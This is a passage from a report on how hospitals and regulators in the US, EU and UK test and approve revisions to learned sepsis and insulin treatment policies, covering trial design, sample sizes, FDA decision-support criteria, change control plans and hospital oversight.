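A hospital can test a revised policy in stages, so that cheap tests find the obvious faults before any patient is at risk.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on recent records | Changed advice, known hazards, a large loss of estimated value | Effects of treatments that clinicians rarely gave |
| Simulation | Harm that builds up over a series of the policy's own decisions | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
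| Silent trial | Late or missing live data, advice unsuited to current patients | Clinicians' reactions and the effects of following the advice |
| Supervised use | Confusing displays, frequent overrides, rapid harms such as low glucose | Small changes in mortality |
| Randomised comparison | The effect on patients, including how clinicians use the advice | Rare harms, effects in small groups, later shifts |

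**Replay** should include the old version as well as the new one, with clinicians reviewing the cases where the two disagree.

**Simulation** is the only step before live use in which the policy's advice determines what happens next. Frost and colleagues tested how time intervals affect insulin policies by training on 18 virtual patients and keeping six others for the final evaluation. Sepsis policies are harder to test because, as Festor and colleagues note, no sepsis simulator is good enough to explore safety limits.

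In a **silent trial**, the policy runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its recommendations. Silent trials are good for finding technical faults. If a fault affects 1% of patients, a trial of 300 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. Running both versions silently also shows how often their recommendations would differ for current patients.

A silent trial can't show whether the advice works. Suppose the policy that treats only high-risk patients early runs silently on 1,000 patients from the two-group sepsis example. Its advice differs from the clinicians' decisions for about 290 of them, including 150 high-risk patients for whom the clinicians chose to wait. About 55% of those 150 survive. The trial can't show that 65% would have survived with early treatment, because none of them received it. Off-policy evaluation on the new records avoids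 the problem of outdated data, but not confounding. The policy also isn't tested on the patient states that its own advice would have produced.

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent testing complicates consent and equipoise, because researchers may be withholding information that clinicians could act on. A hospital should decide beforehand what would justify telling the clinical team, such as a dangerous drug interaction the team appears to have missed.

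In **supervised use**, clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it. This protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* explains that this is difficult because a policy meant to improve on current care will sometimes disagree with clinicians. They must then tell a better idea from a harmful one, perhaps without an explanation. The study tested doctors in a physical simulation that included deliberately unsafe advice. A hospital could run a similar test before relying on its doctors to catch errors. High acceptance rates, like those in the two insulin trials, could mean that the advice was good or that doctors had stopped checking it.

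*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* plans a different test, in which 350 critical care clinicians read written cases and try to tell AI recommendations from those of real clinicians. Passing would suggest the advice isn't bizarre, but a policy could also pass by copying clinicians' mistakes or fail because it improved on their decisions.

### How many patients would a randomised comparison need?

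Suppose 20% of patients die under the current version, and the hospital wants to show that mortality under the new version is less than two percentage points higher. If the two versions are in fact equally good, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the mortality rate and d is the margin. The value 1.96 limits the chance of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of accepting an equally good one. So

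n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 7.84 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

The trial would need about 12,600 patients in total. A hospital that treats 500 patients with sepsis a year would take about 25 years to enrol them. The CLOVERS fluid trial planned for 2,320 patients, according to *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*. A non-inferiority trial of that size could rule out only increases of about 4.7 points or more.

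| Margin | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,100 |
| 2 points | 6,300 |
| 4 points | 1,600 |

An average over all patients is also a poor test of a revision that changes the advice for few of them. If the two versions give different advice to only 10% of patients, a two-point increase in overall mortality means a 20-point increase among those patients. A better trial would run both versions in the background and randomise only the patients on whom they disagree. Assuming the same 20% mortality among these patients, ruling out a 20-point increase would take about 63 patients in each group. With about 1,000 in each group, the trial could rule out a five-point increase, equivalent to half a point across all patients.

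Sepsis policies make repeated decisions for each patient, so the share of patients affected by a disagreement is larger than the share of decisions. If two versions disagree on 5% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, 46% of patients will have at least one in twelve decisions. The hospital can randomise each patient to one version at the first disagreement and use that version for the rest of the stay.

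### Randomising patients, doctors or hospitals

Ying and colleagues randomised individual patients, a design that needs the fewest patients and makes sicker patients about equally likely to end up in either group. But as Wang and Baiocchi pointed out, doctors carry advice over from one patient to the next. That would make the versions look more alike than they are, which is especially risky in a non-inferiority trial because a worse version is more likely to pass.

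Cluster randomisation reduces this problem by assigning whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or hospital. Patients in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. If ρ is 0.01 and each hospital contributes 200 patients, the factor is about 3, and the trial needs about 18,800 patients in each group instead of 6,300. With six patients per doctor, about the median in the trial of AI record review, it needs about 6,600.

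Hospitals can also switch back and forth between two policies. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial with this cluster-crossover design, VASSPR, which compares two hospital guidelines for vasopressin timing, with death within 28 days as the main outcome. Comparing each hospital partly with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals. The design suits software because changing versions is easy, though doctors may remember the previous version's advice.

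In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with the old version and switches to the new one in random order. Managers may like this because it matches an ordinary rollout. But patients treated with the new version are, on average, treated later in the trial. Suppose four hospitals of equal size switch one at a time over five periods, and mortality falls steadily everywhere from 20% to 18% for unrelated reasons. A simple comparison would find mortality one point lower with the new version even if it had no effect. Analysts can adjust for time, but this would be difficult if a new guideline affected hospitals differently. Every hospital also ends up using the new version before anyone knows whether it is safe. For a revision that might do harm, a cluster-crossover trial is the better choice.

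### When does evidence from the old version carry over?

Trial evidence can carry over to a revised policy only if the version tested in the trial is known. Munoz and colleagues found that reports often omitted the version. If it is known, the hospital can replay both versions on past cases and see how much of the tested advice is unchanged in the revision.

The case for a new trial is strongest when the revision changes the reward, the drugs or the kind of patient. Replacing iNCDSS with RL-DITR would be such a change. Both recommend insulin doses for similar patients, but iNCDSS predicts the doses doctors would choose, while RL-DITR looks for better ones, so we can learn little about RL-DITR from a trial of iNCDSS. Gottesman and colleagues found that even refitting the same model can change much of its advice. Munoz and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on process measures alone.

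The argument for lighter testing is that delay also harms patients. After a population or coding shift, the old version may no longer be safe, and a years-long trial would keep it in use. Some revisions only fix a fault. For example, if laboratory software starts reporting glucose in a new unit, nobody should randomise patients between the correct conversion and the wrong one.

| Revision to a policy already tested in a trial | Does the old evidence carry over? | Reasonable test |
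|---|---|---|
| Technical repair that restores the tested advice | Yes | Replay and a brief silent trial |
| Refit with few, small dose changes | Mostly | Replay, silent trial, then supervised use with close monitoring |
| New reward or learning method | Only in part | All earlier steps, then randomisation where the versions disagree |
| New drug or group of patients | Very little | All earlier steps, then a randomised comparison with current care |

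The size of the change in advice is a better guide to how much testing a revision needs than the amount of new code, because a one-line change to a dose limit can affect every patient and a complete rewrite may affect none. Each replay should include the version from the original trial as well as the latest one, to catch gradual decline across revisions.

This lighter approach depends on a good trial of an earlier version. The insulin software has one, at least for short stays on specialist wards. I found no equivalent in the published evidence on sepsis policies, so showing that a revised sepsis policy matches its predecessor would not show that it helps patients.

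## What do regulators require before a revision is released?

In the United States, the requirements depend first on whether a treatment policy is legally a medical device. If it isn't, the FDA doesn't review the policy or its revisions. If it is, the developer needs a new authorisation for any revision that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan that covers the revision. The European Union and the United Kingdom start from similar questions but treat planned changes differently.

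### When is a treatment policy a medical device?

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Software for health professionals is excluded if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law but, unlike the law itself, is not binding on developers. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

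The table applies the criteria to a policy that chooses fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours for patients with sepsis and to one that advises a primary care doctor on statins.

| Criterion | What the law asks of the software | Sepsis dosing policy | Statin adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring devices | Probably fails if it uses repeated monitor readings | Passes if it uses separate laboratory results |
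| 2. Information | It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Fails for the same monitor readings | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations | It supports a professional's decision about care | Fails if it gives one specific dose | Passes if it offers a list of options |
| 4. Independent review | It lets the professional check the basis of the advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Fails because the decision is urgent | Passes only if it explains its evidence well |

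For the first criterion, the FDA distinguishes a single measurement from a pattern. Vital signs a nurse takes at separate visits are generally not a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings are, even if the software gets them from the patient's record. The agency accepts that there is a continuum between the two. A sepsis policy that summarises many monitor readings in each four-hour step is close to the hourly example, and a revision with shorter steps would be even closer.

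The third criterion excludes software that gives a specific treatment directive. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception is unlikely to apply to a sepsis policy, because clinicians' disagreement over doses suggests that more than one option is appropriate.

In one FDA example, software that reads a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel (a set of routine blood tests) and recommends several options for intravenous fluid can fall outside the device rules if it also meets the fourth criterion. Redesigning a sepsis policy to show a ranked list of doses would likewise help with the third criterion, but the choice would still be urgent. The FDA also lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, and a policy that also chooses the dose has a weaker case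 for exemption.

The statin adviser is more likely to qualify, because the FDA's examples of software that can qualify include one that lists suitable cholesterol drugs based on a patient's cholesterol and demographics. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the software show which patient data are missing.

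Showing a doctor the basis for a recommendation may be harder for a learned policy than for software that applies a guideline. For example, the FDA treats software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies as a device, because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A statin policy based on similar past patients could show the doctor those patients' treatments and results, but a neural network for coronary disease has no such list. In Pei and colleagues' sepsis system, the explanation is written after another model has fixed the dose, so it may not describe the real basis for the choice.

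A revision can also turn exempt software into a device. For example, a diabetes adviser could lose its exemption if it started to use continuous glucose monitoring, replaced its list of options with a single insulin dose, or gave its advice directly to patients. Developers therefore need to check the four criteria again at each revision.

### Has the FDA relaxed its position on urgent decisions?

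The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, and the 2026 guidance removed most of that discussion. Lawyers disagree about what this change means. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that the agency has backed away from its concerns about urgency and automation, so more software can avoid the device rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which covers the 6 January version, finds that the FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion and kept its overall approach. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes an analysis spread across the third and fourth criteria.

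The FDA's text supports Covington and Cooley. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Since software must meet all four criteria, failing the fourth is enough to make it a device.

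Urgency also remains part of the third criterion. The 29 January text uses it repeatedly in its examples, although the National Law Review suggested that the leftover wording in that criterion might be an oversight. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can benefit from the single-option exception, while software that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. In many other examples, the FDA cites the third and fourth criteria together without separating the reasons.

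Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". This makes little difference for a vasopressor dose in septic shock, but it matters more for a policy such as the diuretic one, which makes a recommendation once a day to patients who are short of breath. Its developers would be wise to ask the FDA before assuming that a daily recommendation isn't time-critical.

### Which revisions need a new submission?

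Devices reach the US market by three main routes. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval. Many others use a 510(k) submission, which compares the device with one already on the market. De Novo classification is for new types of device that have no suitable comparison but whose risks the FDA can control without premarket approval.

Binding regulations require the developer of a 510(k) device to make another submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The rules are stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement. Developers document smaller changes in their quality system, the procedures they use to control design and manufacture.

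Under either test, refitting a sepsis policy would probably require a submission if it changed many of the recommended vasopressor doses. A repair that restores the advice the FDA originally reviewed is much easier to justify as a minor change.

Since December 2022, section 515C of the same Act has also let a developer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the developer can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission. The section covers devices in general, and the FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

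### The three parts of a change control plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the August 2025 version.

The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting data from new sources, and improving performance for a particular group of existing patients. The developer states how often updates will happen, whether staff or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use.

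The FDA will consider automatic updates, but it suggests that developers limit how far the software can change itself. It treats local versions as needing their own justification. A plan for one national sepsis policy would therefore not allow each hospital to retrain its own copy.

The **modification protocol** explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. Several of the FDA's recommendations address problems that arise with treatment policies:

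- Developers should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that test results reflect current patients and current care.
- They should keep test data away from the people developing the model, and generally collect it from different sites. If they plan to use the same test data repeatedly, they should explain how they will prevent bias.
- They should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.
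- They should commit to recording any failure they can't resolve and to not releasing that update.

The last recommendation allows the developer to test again if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. That is reasonable after a data-processing fault, but repeated tests also give a worse policy more chances to pass. A plan should specify in advance who decides whether a test was faulty, and that person should not see which result would favour the update.

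The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias against particular groups, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, an update that lowers vasopressor doses and another that reduces fluid might each be acceptable alone, but together they might leave some patients undertreated.

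A developer must follow the plan exactly. Departing from it would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. The FDA also recommends that developers use the labelling to tell users that the device has a plan and what each update changed.

### Does an authorised plan for treatment advice exist?

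All six examples in the FDA's guidance are hypothetical. The closest to a treatment recommendation policy is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a health professional then enters. The developer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was too little data at first.

In the first version of the example, the developer collects new clinical data, checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and meets the limits in the plan, so no new submission is needed. In the second, the developer has to use a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer) from the one in the plan. This requires a new submission, even though the FDA had authorised the retraining itself. A sepsis developer who promised to measure 90-day survival but could obtain data only on survival to discharge would also need a new submission.

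This example shows that the FDA is willing in principle to consider plans for treatment advice, but not what evidence it would accept for a learned dosing policy. Developers and hospitals can look for precedents in the public summaries of authorised devices, which the FDA recommends should describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements.

### An illustrative plan for a sepsis policy

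Suppose the FDA has authorised a locked policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care, and a good trial supported the original version. The developer wants to retrain it once a year. The limits below are invented for illustration, and a real developer would have to justify each one clinically.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Staff refit the policy each year and release one version to all hospitals. The inputs, four-hour steps, dose levels, reward and intended patients stay the same. |
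| Training data | Five years of admissions, ending before the test year |
| Test data | The latest year with complete 90-day outcomes, including hospitals that supplied no training data. The developer uses each test year once. |
| Groups | Age, sex, race and ethnicity, kidney disease, and hospital |
| Limit on changed advice | The advice changes for at most 10% of patients compared with the current version and 20% compared with the original. Both limits apply overall and in each group. |
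| Limit on individual doses | No dose moves by more than one level, and the policy recommends no treatment that clinicians gave to fewer than 20 similar patients. |
| Limit on estimated survival | The lower 95% confidence limit is no more than one percentage point below the current version and two points below the original. |
| Known hazards | The new version makes no more hazardous decisions than either earlier version, overall or in any group. |
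| Live testing | A silent trial of at least 300 patients, then supervised use at two hospitals |
| Rollback | Staff restore the previous version within an hour if deaths cross the stop limit or clinicians find a dangerous recommendation. If a required input fails, they switch the advice off. |

The limit on the share of patients whose advice changes is the most useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened under a different treatment. If 10% of patients get different advice and mortality among them rises by ten percentage points, overall mortality rises by one point, whether or not there is unmeasured confounding. But the developer has to count the changes in existing records, and the share may be different once clinicians follow the new advice and patients reach different states.

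Without a comparison with the original policy, five updates could together change the advice for up to half of patients. If the limits didn't also apply within each group, all the changes could fall on one group that makes up 10% of patients, and everyone in it would get different advice.

Testing the survival limit requires a great deal of data. If the new advice affects 10% of patients, the one-point margin amounts to ten points among those affected. If 20% of patients die and the two versions are equally good, an 80% chance of passing requires about 198 effective patients for each version, according to the sample-size formula for a non-inferiority trial with 1.645 in place of 1.96.

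If the effective sample size is 6% of the records, as it was for Sun and Tang's four-hour policy, the developer needs about 3,300 affected patients. Finding that many would take about 33,000 admissions in the test year, more than the 18,377 stays in Sun and Tang's dataset. A single hospital couldn't run this plan, and even a large network might have to accept a wider margin or run a trial on the patients whose advice changes.

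Effects on survival are even harder to test in small groups. A group that makes up 5% of those 33,000 admissions would include about 165 patients with changed advice, but the effective sample size would be about ten, which is too small for a useful survival test. The plan's limits on changed advice and hazardous decisions can still be applied to the group, and clinicians could review all 165 cases by hand. The impact assessment should state that the effect on survival in such groups is unknown.

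Rolling back to the previous version is safe only if that version still suits the patients and the data. If a laboratory changes the unit for lactate, for example, both versions will receive the wrong value, so the plan is to switch the advice off instead. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand how clinicians will treat patients who are partway through a course when the version changes.

Several other revisions would fall outside this plan.

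| Revision | Why the plan doesn't cover it |
|---|---|
| A new reward, such as one with a penalty for low blood pressure | The plan keeps the reward fixed |
| One-hour steps | The policy would make four times as many decisions, and the tests assume four-hour steps |
| Adding vasopressin or steroids | The policy would advise on drugs that the FDA did not review |
| Use in adolescents or on general wards | The intended patients or setting would change |
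| Separate retraining at each hospital | The plan allows one version for all hospitals |
| Giving doses without a clinician's approval | The software would control treatment instead of advising on it |
| A refit that changes advice for 15% of patients | It fails a limit, although retraining is a listed change |

The FDA might authorise a different plan that included a new reward or shorter steps, if the developer described the change precisely and could test it. A new patient group or drug would be much harder to include, because the agency believes it can rarely judge such changes in advance. In its example of imaging software packaged with a drug, either a population outside the intended use or a new dosing regimen requires a new submission.

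A plan also can't make up for weak evidence about the original policy. The FDA authorises the device and the plan together, and it can authorise the device alone if the developer withdraws the plan. No sepsis dosing policy has yet been tested in the kind of trial assumed here, so getting the original policy authorised is the larger obstacle.

### US guidance still in progress

The FDA has a separate draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle and on what to include in marketing submissions. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Developers can use the draft to anticipate the FDA's questions, but it may change.

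Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, with comments due by 19 October. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA paper contains 26 questions, including some about software agents.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The first is how strongly the software directs the user towards an action, or whether it acts by itself. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Pei and colleagues' language-model system for sepsis would rank high on the second scale, and its rank on the first would depend on how much freedom the clinician keeps.

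The FDA proposes an approach to pre-release testing loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first run benchmark tests without patients and then confirm the results clinically. This could suit a language model that answers many kinds of question. For a dosing policy, however, good answers to written cases would be weak evidence about survival, so developers would have to rely mostly on the clinical stage.

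The FDA is also still working out how to measure performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for practical methods for doing so (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the AI Act of 2024 are both binding in the EU. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and it is class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis dosing policy would probably be class III. A statin adviser could be in a lower class, but unlike in the United States, it would not be exempt just because the doctor can review the basis for its advice.

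An independent assessment organisation, called a notified body, must certify devices in these classes. For a class III device, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Retraining that changes vasopressor doses would almost certainly need this approval. For lower classes, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

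The term "significant change" has a narrower use in the Regulation, where it applies to older devices still sold under certificates from the previous EU directives. These devices can stay on the market for a limited period, provided their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. A manufacturer that substantially revises such a device's software could therefore lose this temporary protection.

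The AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

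This resembles the American plan, but it applies only under the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted, has no equivalent to section 515C. A manufacturer that specifies its annual retraining in advance could avoid a substantial modification under the AI Act and still need approval for the same update under the Medical Device Regulation. It should therefore agree with its notified body beforehand on how both laws will apply.

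The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As adopted, its high-risk rules apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation and removing medical devices from the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Manufacturers should check the amended legal texts before they set a release date.

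Under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, hospitals that make their own devices do not need certification by a notified body if they use the device only within their own institution and do not manufacture it on an industrial scale. They must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration, and review experience from clinical use. They must also explain why no equivalent device on the market meets their patients' needs at an appropriate level.

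A hospital might meet that last condition when it builds a sepsis policy but no longer meet it once a suitable commercial product becomes available. The exemption doesn't allow the hospital to transfer the policy to a separate legal entity, such as another hospital trust. A hospital that buys a certified policy and retrains it could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change might affect compliance.

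### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the binding rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead.

The British regulations, as amended in 2024, do not provide for predetermined change control plans. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published guiding principles for such plans. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the device. The principles are not law, so a developer can't rely on them to avoid an assessment that the regulations require.

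The MHRA has been reforming its rules for software and AI, and its AI Airlock programme tests regulatory problems on real products. Its approach to generative AI was still developing in October 2026, when FDA and MHRA officials discussed more suitable frameworks at an industry conference, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. For now, a developer planning yearly updates in Britain should agree in advance with its approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, on which changes need review.

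### Monitoring duties after release

All three jurisdictions require manufacturers to report serious harm. These deadlines are binding.

| Jurisdiction | Main reporting deadlines |
|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers have 30 calendar days for deaths and serious injuries, or five working days if urgent action is necessary to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days. |
| European Union | Manufacturers have 15 days for serious incidents, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two for a serious public health threat. |
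| Great Britain | The same 15, ten and two days, since June 2025 |

Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting harm from a treatment policy. If a revision raises sepsis mortality from 20% to 21%, nobody can tell which deaths it caused, and a clinician may have no reason to report any of them. EU and British manufacturers must also run a post-market surveillance system that actively collects data on their devices. In the United States, section 515C lets the FDA attach performance requirements to a change control plan and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

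The AI Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor those systems according to the manufacturer's instructions and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For a policy scored on 90-day survival, six months leaves little time to investigate, so a hospital should keep the logs for much longer.

### No numerical standard for off-policy evidence

| | Binding | Not binding |
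|---|---|---|
| United States | The four device criteria, the rules on new submissions, section 515C, and quality and reporting regulations | Guidance on decision support and change control plans, the draft lifecycle guidance, and the generative AI discussion paper |
| European Union | The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act | Guidance on how to interpret them, and the proposed amendments until they become law |
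| Great Britain | The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended | The joint principles for change control plans |

Neither the laws in the table nor the FDA's guidance on decision support and change control plans sets a minimum effective sample size, a limit on importance weights or an acceptable loss of estimated survival. The FDA writes the performance limits in its examples as *x*, *y* and *z*, and leaves the developer to propose the numbers.

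The FDA's advice on testing also fits diagnosis better than treatment. The agency defines the reference standard as the most suitable way to establish each patient's true condition, and it asks whether a gain in sensitivity has reduced specificity. No such standard exists for judging whether a dose of norepinephrine was right.

This gives developers flexibility, but it also lets them choose a method that favours their policy. The best protection is to fix the estimator, the reward, the minimum effective sample size and the acceptable loss before anyone sees the test results. In the United States, developers can discuss these choices with the FDA through its Q-Submission programme before they apply. They should bring their calculation of how many patients the test needs, because even a strict limit offers little protection if the test has too few patients to detect a policy that breaches it.

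## What do hospitals require before they switch versions?

Authorisation lets a developer release a new version of a treatment policy, but it doesn't show that the version suits a particular hospital's patients. The hospital's own review may be the only one a version gets if the software falls outside the device rules or the change is too small to need a submission to the regulator.

### Who approves a change?

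Two American academic health systems have published their procedures in some detail. One is Duke Health, in North Carolina, where a committee oversees clinical algorithms. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. A model goes through development, a silent evaluation, an evaluation of its effectiveness in use, and then general deployment. The committee reviews the evidence before the model moves to the next phase.

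Stanford Health Care first assesses whether a tool is worth having. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment, which includes an ethical review, a simulation of how useful the tool would be in practice, a financial projection and a monitoring plan. Of the first six tools Stanford assessed, two moved on to planning and implementation.

Duke's phases are easier to apply to a revision, because the hospital has already decided it wants the tool. Stanford's simulation becomes relevant again if the revision changes the workload. For example, if a revised sepsis policy starts vasopressors in twice as many patients, the hospital needs enough beds and nurses to look after them.

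*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Testing rates have probably risen since 2023. The survey didn't cover retesting after each update, which is probably less common.

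### A supplier's update and a hospital's own

Whether a hospital bought its software or built it in-house matters more when the software is updated than when it is first adopted. A hospital can take months to decide whether to buy a policy, but when the supplier later changes that policy, the new version may arrive with the next upgrade of the record system.

| | Supplier's update | Hospital's own revision |
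|---|---|---|
| Who knows what changed | The supplier, plus whatever it tells the hospital | The hospital's development team |
| Training data | Often other hospitals' patients | Local patients, many of them treated on the old version's advice |
| Main weakness of the review | The hospital can't inspect the training or the code | The people who built the revision may also judge it |
| Useful local test | Run both versions on recent local patients before the switch | The same, by staff who did not build the revision |
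| Going back | Possible only while the supplier supports the old version | Possible only if the hospital kept the old code and settings |

Some hospitals update the models they build in-house on a fixed schedule. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer prediction models every year, according to *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023). A fixed schedule lets reviewers plan their work, but the next update may come too late after a sudden shift in the patient population.

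### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of local testing concerns a prediction model sold by Epic, a large supplier of record systems. The model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis but doesn't recommend a treatment.

Michigan Medicine, which also supplied the records for the diuretic policy, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 of its own hospitalisations (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair objection to the threshold results,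 but changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC.

Epic then revised the model, as Casey Ross reported in STAT in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022). The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on clinicians' antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

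Relying on antibiotic orders was a problem because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An alert that comes after the order gives them little new information, and its accuracy depends on how quickly local doctors act. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics sooner, the model's scores could change even if the patients haven't.

Local training should make the model fit better, but two hospitals with "the new version" then no longer have the same model. The Michigan figures don't apply to a locally trained model, and neither do results from any other hospital that trained its own copy. Every hospital therefore has to do its own testing, including those with few data scientists and few sepsis patients. Testing a treatment policy would take even more work, because each hospital would need off-policy evaluation or a trial.

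### What suppliers have to disclose

The United States is about to end a rule that helped hospitals with this testing. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified health record software have had to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool that comes with it. The rule covers tools that learn from data and produce a recommendation, including a learned treatment policy that the supplier sells as part of the record system.

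The attributes include the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, and descriptions of the training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the dates of release and revision, so a hospital can at least see that a version has changed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label.

A new federal rule, HTI-5, removes the requirement. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The proposed rule would have eliminated 34 of 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The final rule eliminates 14, but it still drops the source attributes. Suppliers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools or keep the attributes up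 to date as a condition of certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the government's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the FDA and the federal discrimination rule already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside.

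The opponents have the better argument on that point, since an approval committee needs the information even if no doctor reads it. The appeal to the FDA is also weak for software that the law exempts from device review. But the attributes were never enough to judge an update, because they described a version in general terms and didn't show which recommendations had changed since the last one.

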